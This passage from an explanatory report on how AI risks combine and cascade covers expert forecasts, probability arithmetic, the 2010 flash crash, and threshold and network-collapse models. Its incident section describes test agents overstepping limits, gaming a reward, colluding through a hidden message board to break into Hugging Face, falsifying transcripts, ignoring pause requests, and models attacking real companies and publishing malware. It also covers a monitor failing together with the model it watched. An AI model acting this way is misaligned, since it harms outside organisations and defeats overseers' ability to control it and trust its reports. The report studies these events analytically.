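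The five-year horizon may have hidden some of this concern. Overreliance ranked eighth of 24 when all 272 experts picked the three risks that worried them most, but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry about harms that the severity scale doesn't fully capture. They also admit that the scale's thresholds are easier to imagine for an attack than for a gradual social change.

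Other experts thought a sudden disaster was possible by 2030. One predicted that AI would by then reliably complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and considered this forecast conservative. A misaligned system with that ability could carry out a long and sophisticated cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will pass 80 hours well before 2030, but it measures the length of tasks that AI completes only 50% of the time.

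A third opinion partly reconciles these two, since it shows how experts could agree about when to act even if they disagree about when the damage will occur. One expert, worried about the loss of human agency, thought that people would neglect the problem over the next five years, and that those years might be the only chance to avoid the worst outcomes. On this view, the harm may come much later. For example, a company that dismisses its last experienced engineers in 2028 may not need them until 2040, but it could have kept them most easily in 2028.

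The same expert suspected that interactions between AI systems would be the mechanism. Millions of agents might together behave in ways nobody intended, while society depended on them too heavily to switch them off. Another expert warned that connecting unreliable systems and giving them more permissions would amplify many existing risks and let failures spread from one system to the next.

One participant, asked for their top three concerns, said the concerns were most worrying in combination. In their example, the three largest AI companies collect a critical mass of personal data and sell it to a government, which uses it for surveillance. The questionnaire scored each risk separately, so participants could not rate such a combination.

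### Combining the probabilities

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one catastrophe would occur, and they warn that catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The separate percentages still limit what that probability could be. For the five risks in the table, under business as usual, the possibilities are as follows.

| How the five catastrophes relate | Chance of at least one | Chance of all five | Average number, if any occurs |
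|---|---|---|---|
| Full overlap | 21.5% | 12.8% | 4.2 |
| Independence | 63% | 0.02% | 1.4 |
| No overlap | 89.9% | 0% | 1 |

If the catastrophes overlap fully, each one happens only when all the likelier ones do, so the chance of at least one equals the chance of the most likely one. If no two ever happen together, the chance of at least one is the sum of the five percentages. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all five is 0.785 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.834 × 0.872, or 37%, so the chance of at least one is 63%.

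The other two columns matter as much for compound risk. Shared causes make it less likely that any catastrophe will happen, but much more likely that several will happen together. Full overlap would lower the chance of at least one catastrophe from 63% to 21.5%, but the bad outcomes would be far worse, with about four of the five catastrophes happening at once. Shared causes are common enough among these risks that, if one accepts the experts' numbers, the truth probably lies between independence and full overlap.

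The categories may also count the same catastrophe twice. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, study co-author Peter Slattery told Burnham that competitive dynamics is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Suppose a company rushes out a poorly tested model and criminals use it to shut down power grids. An expert on AI races could count this under competitive dynamics, and an expert on cyberattacks under weapons and cyberattacks. Without competitive dynamics, the figure that assumes independence falls from 63% to 56%. Dangerous capabilities and weapons overlap too, because an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon fits both categories. Treating those two as a single risk of 21.5% lowers the figure again, to 44%.

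Adding the separate probabilities gives the average number of catastrophes to expect, whether or not the risks are related. The top five add up to about 0.9. Another 13 risks have at least 10% each and the remaining six at least 5% each, so the total is at least 2.5. Taken literally, the panel's answers imply that an average of at least 2.5 of the 24 risks will cause a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. Double counting could explain part of this, and many experts were also likely thinking of something milder than the word "catastrophe" suggests.

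### What $100 billion buys

Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. Even the higher figure is easy to reach if an expert adds up losses over the five years. In their comments, several experts treat it as $20 billion a year, and one writes that AI-assisted financial scams have already passed that level.

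Another expert pointed out that the threshold could be met without any disaster. A million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion in pay if they were out of work for a year, and this could happen while society as a whole was flourishing.

Cybercrime shows how low the threshold is. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). If AI progress is slow, the median expert in the institute's survey expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Linear interpolation gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030, counting only losses reported to the FBI. AI would be responsible for only part of that, but an expert who counted AI's share of losses worldwide could reasonably predict a "catastrophe" without expecting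 a crisis.

One expert's comment on cyberattacks comes close to the adaptation view. The expert compared them to earthquakes, which still do great damage in places that have learned to build for them and rebuild afterwards. This expert expected attackers and defenders to reach a rough balance and thought society could probably recover from large attacks if it prepared, but still expected catastrophic losses. A high score in this study is therefore compatible with all three positions, including the view that society will cope.

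The thresholds aren't equivalent either. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The published averages also combine every type of harm, so readers can't tell how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities refers to deaths and how much to financial losses. This is the study's most serious limitation for estimating the chance of civilisational collapse.

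### Why forecasting tournaments give lower figures

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar described in an article with the institute. In the tournament, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions) made predictions about precisely defined questions. The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.01%.

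The expert figure is about one-sixtieth of the Delphi panel's 21.5%, but the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. The Delphi study's threshold was one million. The tournament also ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The gap could come from the differences in definition, date or choice of participants, and these two studies alone aren't enough to separate those effects.

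In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys regularly, about AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people. If AI progress is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08%. If AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks, the median estimate rises to 1%. The institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold, which fits its figures for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

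Even four years after the first tournament, experts who considered deaths on that scale gave probabilities far below 10%. These are still not negligible, because a 1% chance of losing 800 million people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, although that estimate assumes rapid progress.

LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of this happening by the end of 2050 and, if it did, a 25% chance of it happening by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough estimate of 16% by 2031. This is lower than the Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone, even though the Delphi study used the same financial threshold and a death threshold 20,000 times higher.

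The Delphi experts may look much more pessimistic than the LEAP experts partly because the Delphi scale covers more than single events. It also includes losses that build up across many incidents, as well as damage to democracy and privacy. LEAP's answers don't suggest that damage to democracy explains the whole difference. Even assuming rapid AI progress, LEAP's median expert gave only about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. The Delphi scale sets a higher threshold, a global collapse of democratic norms by 2030.

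### Who answers, and how to average them

People who worry about AI are probably more likely to volunteer for a survey about its dangers. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them took part. Most of the other participants presumably came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Each expert rated only their own areas, and someone who chose to study AI-assisted weapons may already think them unusually dangerous.

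Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), attendees at a Harvard discussion gave a median estimate of about 50% for the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The Harvard audience were not specialists, and the wording and date also differed, so self-selection doesn't account for the whole gap. LEAP reduces the problem by choosing its participants, whom *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes as a "carefully chosen panel" of 339 experts. Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, also co-wrote the LEAP paper.

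Saeri and colleagues report means, while the LEAP figures are medians, and comparing one group's mean with another's median exaggerates the difference between them. A few very high answers can pull up a mean without moving the median. Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median. The Delphi experts disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophe, so their median may also be well below their mean.

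No one has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about AGI forecasts and adds that the wording of a question can substantially change the answers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. That is a reason to discount the Delphi figures somewhat, but superforecasters' success at predicting elections or wars may not carry over to a technology that changes this quickly.

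Forecasts can depend more on who makes them than on anything else. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Both groups were considering the same outcome, so different thresholds can't explain the gap.

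Forecasters' written reasons in LEAP's 2026 survey point to two disagreements behind such numbers. Some thought AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others expected the main non-AI dangers to remain separate. They also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't meet the survey's definition because the models were already public.

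## What incidents and trends show about how AI risks interact

The best-documented case of AI risks combining in practice happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI published an account in August, and two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published another the same day.

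### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it puts on public models to measure the models' full capabilities. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that could find previously unknown security flaws.

Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up, and looked for ways to get a passing score without doing them. This is reward hacking, which means pursuing whatever earns the reward instead of what the designer wanted.

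The isolation also failed in two ways. Agents reached the internet from an environment that should have blocked it, and they reached one another through a software service they all used. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

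The direct harm was limited. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took four private code repositories and saw some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. The agents also gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI, and the company later paused some of its training.

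None of this improved any score. Most of the agents already had the flag, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it however they got it. But some had wrongly inferred from the public description of ExploitGym that the scorer would also check their method, and they spread that mistake on the board. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

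### Whether the conditions met by chance

OpenAI's technical report describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. From the evidence in the two reports, these conditions seem to have produced one another rather than coincided by chance, as that wording suggests. Agents given impossible tasks looked for outside help and found the shared service, where they came across other agents. Each newcomer then got everyone else's discoveries from the board. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved.

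Training also linked the conditions. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training rewarded some of the cheating. Agents had built an earlier message board in May. OpenAI's repairs in early July unintentionally erased it, and agents built another within about a day of tests restarting.

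The number of agents also matters. If each of 20,000 agents had a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a message board (both figures are invented), there would be an 86% chance that at least one did, and the others would only have to find it.

There is some direct evidence that the combination had a greater effect than its parts would have had separately. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. In one exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline on a shared board. Other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left.

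In a test it built afterwards, OpenAI also found that running the model with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that result carries over to what happened in July, changing this one condition would have prevented most of the harm. However, the result is OpenAI's own, and a reduction that large is at the favourable end of what it reported.

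The outside investigation also had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, focused on one week of activity, and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that the agents had falsified, so the misbehaviour damaged part of the record needed to understand it.

### One contractor behind several incidents

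OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The company later found a fourth incident, from January. Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May.

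All of these happened in tests run by Irregular, a contractor that examines unreleased models for several leading developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also compromised an outside organisation in one of Irregular's tests, separately from the Hugging Face attack. Four competitors had therefore hired the same supplier, and its test environments had internet access that should have been off or under control, which is a common cause in the strict sense. Because the companies disclosed the incidents one after another from July to September, readers could easily have mistaken them for a spreading rebellion.

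The cases shared a contractor, but how much else they had in common is less clear. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario, in which the name of a fictional target company matched a real web domain. That explanation fits one of Anthropic's incidents and one of Google's. But Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents, so the fault must have extended beyond one company name. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not say how many incidents there had been.

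The models also behaved differently once they were on the internet:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued, taking credentials and reaching a production database.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour.
- An internal Anthropic model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.
- Gemini stopped in all three cases before doing further damage, according to Google's account in ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).
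- Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 made changes to its victim's internal systems, a source told Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*.

Anthropic first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it changed its view after running experiments. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's good behaviour may have been luck, because it usually kept attacking when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript. Irregular's mistake explains why the models could reach outsiders, but the damage also depended on how each model behaved and how well each victim had protected itself.

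A better contractor would not have prevented all of these incidents. The Hugging Face agents broke out of OpenAI's own environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a test where the model took unauthorised actions. All the cases involved giving capable models an attack to carry out with their safeguards off. Competition may be an underlying cause. Irregular says that developers typically want results in 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to check a complicated environment, although nobody has shown that haste caused the error.

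### The flash crash of 2010

Automated systems could trigger failures in one another long before language models existed. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, a large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

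High-frequency trading programs bought many of these contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. As prices fell, other automated traders withdrew, which left fewer buyers, and the fall spread from futures to individual shares.

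The exchange's software then paused futures trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and soon recovered. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Even with a record of every transaction, people still disagree about how much to blame the large seller, the high-frequency traders and a London trader who had been placing fake orders.

The classifications below apply categories from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) to these cases. The paper distinguishes three types of failure: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in one another's way; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate in ways that people don't want. It also lists seven risk factors, including network effects, destabilising dynamics and emergent agency, where a group of agents develops abilities or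 goals that its members lack.

| Case | How the failures were linked | Failure mode | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Conditions that reinforced one another | Collusion, with some miscoordination | The victim's detection, and many agents' runs ending |
| Irregular's tests | Common cause | None, because each agent worked alone | Some models stopping, and other runs ending |
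| Flash crash | Cascade with feedback | Closest to conflict | An automatic pause and cancelled trades |

The Hugging Face agents divided up the work and shared what they found, which is collusion, though they also disrupted one another's experiments and ignored requests to pause. The traders in the flash crash had competing aims but were not fighting one another, and "destabilising dynamics" describes the event better than any of the taxonomy's three failure modes. The taxonomy leaves out the cases at Irregular because it covers only interactions among agents, and a shared supplier can cause a run of failures among agents that never interact.

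The Mythos 5 case became a small cascade after the model acted. One of the systems that ran its package belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model had not targeted the company, but it used the credentials it collected there to enter more of the company's systems.

An exchange can also stop all trading in a contract at once and cancel the trades afterwards. The victims in 2026 had no equivalent, because no one can stop all internet traffic at once and a company can't undo the copying of its data.

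### Jobs and persuasion

The evidence on slower harms is statistical, and their causes are much harder to establish. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their paper, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", describes a problem for people starting their careers.

A 19% relative gap also doesn't mean that 19% of jobs were lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups of occupations each employ 100 young people. If the exposed group shrinks to 95 and the other grows to 117, the gap is 19%, but the exposed group has lost only five jobs.

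Several factors other than AI could explain the gap. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. A change in American tax rules that year made software development more expensive for a time, and some junior work may have moved abroad. The first version of the study, in 2025, partly accounted for these factors by comparing workers within the same firm, and it still found a gap when it excluded computing jobs. These results make AI a plausible cause of at least some of the gap, but they don't rule out another change that affected young office workers in particular, such as firms deciding that training people remotely was not worth the effort.

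Persuasion is easier to study because researchers can run experiments. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donations make this stronger evidence than a survey of opinions. But the participants had agreed to a conversation, whereas a campaign must first get people's attention. The study therefore measures AI's ability to persuade and provides little evidence of how much manipulation is taking place.

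### What incident counts leave out

Stanford's AI Index counted 233 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Incident databases depend largely on news reports and submissions, so their counts rise when AI causes more harm, but also when more people use AI or more journalists look for incidents.

The cases at Irregular show how long the delay can be, since a database compiled in June would have included none of them. Anthropic's January incident came to light only after the company went looking in August. Google's cases from May became public in September, after a newspaper reported them. Google said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked. By the time of its July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations involved, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

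The same cases can also be counted too many times. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists Meta's breach in its monitor as *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary also mentions the similar cases at OpenAI and Anthropic. These would be several incidents if counted by company, but might be only one if counted by cause. METR has documented 44 cases of agents defying their users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Calculating a rate from these cases would require knowing how many tasks the agents carried out.

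Anthropic's second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious as the four incidents. That rate is reassuring, but Anthropic ran the search itself and used its own model to review the suspicious cases.

Slow harms hardly appear in these databases. For example, nobody files an incident report when a firm doesn't hire a graduate. Incident lists therefore tend to make AI risk look more abrupt than it is, so they are a poor basis for choosing between the accumulative and decisive views.

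### Whether one harm has made another worse

To show that two harms interact, a researcher has to find that together they cause more damage than the sum of what each would cause alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI-related job losses alone lower trust in local government by 2 points and AI-generated misinformation alone lowers it by 3. If trust falls by 5 points in towns that suffer both, the harms merely add up. If it falls by 9, the other 4 points come from the interaction. The researcher needs places that suffered each harm alone, both harms, and neither, and some reason to think those places were otherwise alike.

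The studies above were not designed to test whether young people who can't find work become easier to persuade. The employment figures don't measure persuasion, and the persuasion experiments don't compare people who lost jobs with people who kept them. Research on earlier automation suggests that it can change politics. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found that western Europeans whose work was more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right, but this doesn't show whether AI persuasion would strengthen the effect.

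An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), comes closer to measuring two AI harms together. Across experiments with nearly 77,000 people, the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. The effort to make a model persuasive was a common cause of more manipulation and more false information, but the study doesn't show that either harm increased the other.

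The Hugging Face incident is a clearer example. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, so a protection against misuse hindered the defence. Simpson and colleagues describe the same pattern in responses to drought. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and still finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. The episode gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for open models.

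Protections can also fail together with the systems they watch. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught its incidents, and found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it made the same mistake as the model.

AI risks have been observed interacting within a company's computer systems, where people can read the messages, see an agent change course and re-run the episode with one condition changed. Across a society, the links between job loss, persuasion and distrust remain plausible but mostly unmeasured. Both the accumulative view and the near-term view rely on these society-wide links.

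### Warnings and resilience

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last we get. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argues in a letter about Meta's breach that the government can't wait for "a more consequential incident" before setting testing standards. Google, by contrast, treated Gemini's decision to stop as proof that its protections worked, and Anthropic ended its July report with "cautious optimism".

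Both readings can be right, because one concerns how often dangerous sequences begin and the other concerns how often something stops them before they do great damage. The incidents of 2026 should raise anyone's estimate of how often they begin, but every contained incident is also some evidence of resilience.

Contained incidents are stronger evidence of resilience when they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a fragile world would contain 80% of incidents and a resilient one 98%. Six contained incidents in a row would then be 3.4 times as likely in the resilient world. But if the six share a fault and amount to only two independent tests, the ratio falls to 1.5, which is weak evidence.

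How each incident ended matters even more. Defences worked in two cases: Hugging Face detected its intruders, and the public software registry automatically removed Mythos 5's package. The companies that never noticed Claude had no such protection. Harm to them was limited mainly because the model was looking for a flag and had no use for their data. A criminal with the same access would have had a use for it. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack stopped early on 12 July, and the outside investigators don't know why.

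The adaptation view also depends on people learning from small failures, and OpenAI's record before the attack is discouraging. An internal team saw agents using the first message board in late May. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the same activity and advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed signals. The response became much faster only after an outsider had been harmed and the attack had been publicly disclosed. Anthropic began its own review two days after the disclosure and halted all its cyber tests the same day.

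## How slow build-up can end in sudden collapse

A series of contained incidents doesn't show how close a system is to failing. A rusting bridge can carry traffic for decades and then collapse within a minute, even if the rusting never speeds up. A short equation shows what would have to be true for AI harms to weaken a society in this way.

### A model with a threshold

Let D be the total damage a society is carrying, and a the inflow of new harm from AI, such as fraud, outages and lost jobs. The speed at which damage changes, dD/dt, is then

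dD/dt = a − D + D²

The −D term is repair, which removes damage in proportion to how much there is. The D² term is new harm caused by existing harm, as when distrust from one scandal makes the next one harder to settle. This term is tiny while damage is small, but it grows faster than repair as damage increases. All the numbers below are invented, and time is measured in "repair times", where one repair time is how long repair alone would take to remove about 63% of the damage.

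The last two terms add up to −D(1 − D), so the society repairs each unit of damage more slowly as the total grows. Kasirzadeh's accumulative view depends on a claim like this.

At a = 0.16, damage settles at 0.2, where new harm plus feedback (0.16 + 0.04) equals repair. They are also equal at 0.8, but that balance is unstable. Damage just below 0.8 falls back to 0.2, while damage just above it keeps growing. A shock must therefore add more than 0.6 to the settled level to cause a runaway, and this margin is the society's resilience.

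| Inflow of harm (a) | Damage settles at | Shock needed for runaway | Time to halve a small shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.2 | over 0.6 | 1.2 repair times |
| 0.21 | 0.3 | over 0.4 | 1.7 repair times |
| 0.24 | 0.4 | over 0.2 | 3.5 repair times |
| 0.26 | no stable level | none | no recovery |

Between the first row and the third, the inflow grows by half and resilience falls by two thirds. A modest shock that the society could once absorb can now make it collapse, as Kasirzadeh claims. The two balance points meet at a = 0.25, and above that threshold damage grows uncontrollably even without a shock.

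### The slow start of a runaway

Just past the threshold, damage grows very slowly for a long time. At a = 0.26, repair still almost keeps up with damage, which is growing by only 0.01 per repair time when it reaches 0.5. The whole passage takes about 31 repair times, given by the formula π/√d, where d is the distance past the threshold (here 0.01). *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) derives the same formula for the number of steps in a network's collapse.

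A society that starts with damage of 0.4 collapses after about 24 repair times. Damage takes 16 of them to rise to 0.6 and another 6 to reach 1, and the rest of the collapse takes less than 2. The equation gives the shape of the collapse but not its date, which depends on how long a repair time is. If it is a year, the society has about 24 years left, and if it is a month, about two years.

If nobody can reduce the inflow of harm, the society's collapse became unavoidable when the inflow rose above 0.25, long before anyone could see it. If people can reduce the inflow, they have much longer to prevent collapse. Until damage reaches 0.6, they can reverse the process by cutting the inflow from 0.26 to just under 0.24. At 0.8 they would have to cut it below 0.16, and beyond 1 even stopping all new harm would not help. A small cut is therefore enough only early on, when the need for it is hardest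 to see.

In the equation, damage eventually becomes infinite, which can't happen in a real society. The equation describes how a society leaves a stable state, but not the state it ends up in.

### Slower recovery as a warning

The best-known warning sign is critical slowing down, which means that a system near a threshold recovers more slowly from small shocks. In the model, the time a small shock takes to halve roughly triples as the inflow rises from 0.16 to 0.24. *Anticipating critical transitions* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) explains that ordinary fluctuations can reveal this slower recovery without a deliberate test. Each measurement resembles the one before it more closely, and the swings tend to get wider. With one measurement per repair time, the correlation between neighbouring measurements in the model would rise from 0.55 to 0.82 over the same range of inflow.

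A lake experiment provides good evidence for this. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored an adjacent lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web finished changing. But the researchers knew which lake to watch, and they added the predators gradually.

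The signals can miss a collapse, for example when a large shock causes it. At a = 0.16, a shock of 0.7 would cause a runaway even though the society had been recovering quickly from small ones. *Flickering as an early warning signal* points out that systems under strong random shocks tend to tip while still far from the threshold, so slower recovery is of little use as a warning. Such systems may instead "flicker", jumping briefly into the other state and back.

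Faster change also shortens the warning. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports this effect in experiments on a heated system in which sound can build up into violent oscillation. If AI raised the inflow of harm within two or three years, yearly statistics on courts or hospitals would contain too few points to show a trend. Even a real signal may be of no practical use, as *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) concludes about the collapse of honey bee colonies.

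False alarms are at least as serious a problem. Recovery can slow for unrelated reasons, such as a staff shortage in a hospital. In simulations for *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), methods set to detect 90% of approaching transitions raised false alarms at rates of 49% and 55%. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 cities are approaching a threshold. A method that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags half the others would raise 520 alarms, of which only 45, or about 9%, would be correct.

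Historical cases can make warning signals look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) found that common indicators gave too many false positives in simulated systems that had flipped purely by chance. A historian who studied only fallen societies could overrate the signals in the same way.

Scheffer and colleagues accept that indicators can't predict a transition and recommend using them to rank situations from fragile to resilient. In their survey of earlier work, studies of laboratory systems in physics and chemistry gave clear positive results, while the few studies in sociology gave mostly mixed ones. A ranking would still be useful for AI because it could show which hospitals or payment systems need attention first.

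### Cascades through networks

The equation treats a society as a single unit, but failures spread along particular connections. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) describes a network in which each node, such as a person, bank or power station, fails once a fixed fraction of its neighbours have failed. If that fraction is 0.18, a node with five neighbours fails when one of them does, but a node with six fails only when two do.

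Failures can't travel far in a very sparse network because there are too few links. In a very dense one, most nodes have enough healthy neighbours to keep them from failing. Giant cascades occur between these extremes and are extremely rare near the dense end. In one set of 1,000 simulated shocks, one spread through almost the whole network, and it could not have been told apart beforehand from the harmless ones.

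This makes contained incidents less reassuring. If a fragile network contains 99.9% of shocks, it has a 99.4% chance of containing six in a row, close to the 100% chance for a network that can't collapse.

Buldyrev and colleagues studied a system in which power stations depend on a communications network for control, and that network depends on the stations for electricity. When some stations fail, others lose their connection to the main grid. The computers these stations supply then fail, which disables more stations. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes how failures pass back and forth between the two networks until the system reaches a steady state.

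The table applies their formulas to large random networks in which each node has four links on average.

| Nodes removed at random | Still working in a single network | Still working in two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | none |
| 70% | 9% | none |

The single network shrinks smoothly, while the linked pair loses everything between 38% and 39%. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and Havlin, 2025) reports that at the critical point, each failure initially causes one more on average. The cascade can therefore continue for a long time without visibly growing, much like the slow start in the damage equation.

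AI could create this kind of mutual dependence if grid operators relied on models running in data centres that the same grid supplies. Failures in the data centres would not spread back to the grid if the operators could run it without the models. The formulas also assume that a node stops working as soon as the one it depends on fails. Real grids and data centres have batteries, generators and manual controls, so the table probably exaggerates their fragility.

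Links between parts of a system can also hide fragility, as lending between banks did in Vredenburgh's example. Scheffer and colleagues give the example of Caribbean coral reefs, which recovered repeatedly from tropical storms and seemed highly resilient until a sea urchin disease triggered a large-scale collapse in the 1980s. Neighbouring reefs can help repair local damage only while they are healthy themselves.

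Variety can make a network change more gradually under rising stress but also make it more vulnerable to small shocks. Scheffer and colleagues argue that when stress rises on every part of a varied, loosely linked network, the network tends to change gradually because its parts give way at different levels. For a small shock to one part, Watts found that a wider spread of failure thresholds makes giant cascades more likely because it adds nodes that fail easily. Using several AI suppliers would protect banks against a flaw in one model, but a cascade could also start at a badly defended supplier.

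### Normal accidents and polycrisis

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies make serious accidents inevitable. He called these accidents "normal" for that reason, even though they may be rare. The technologies are complex, so small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, which means one step follows another with little time to intervene. Safety devices can contribute to accidents by adding complexity.

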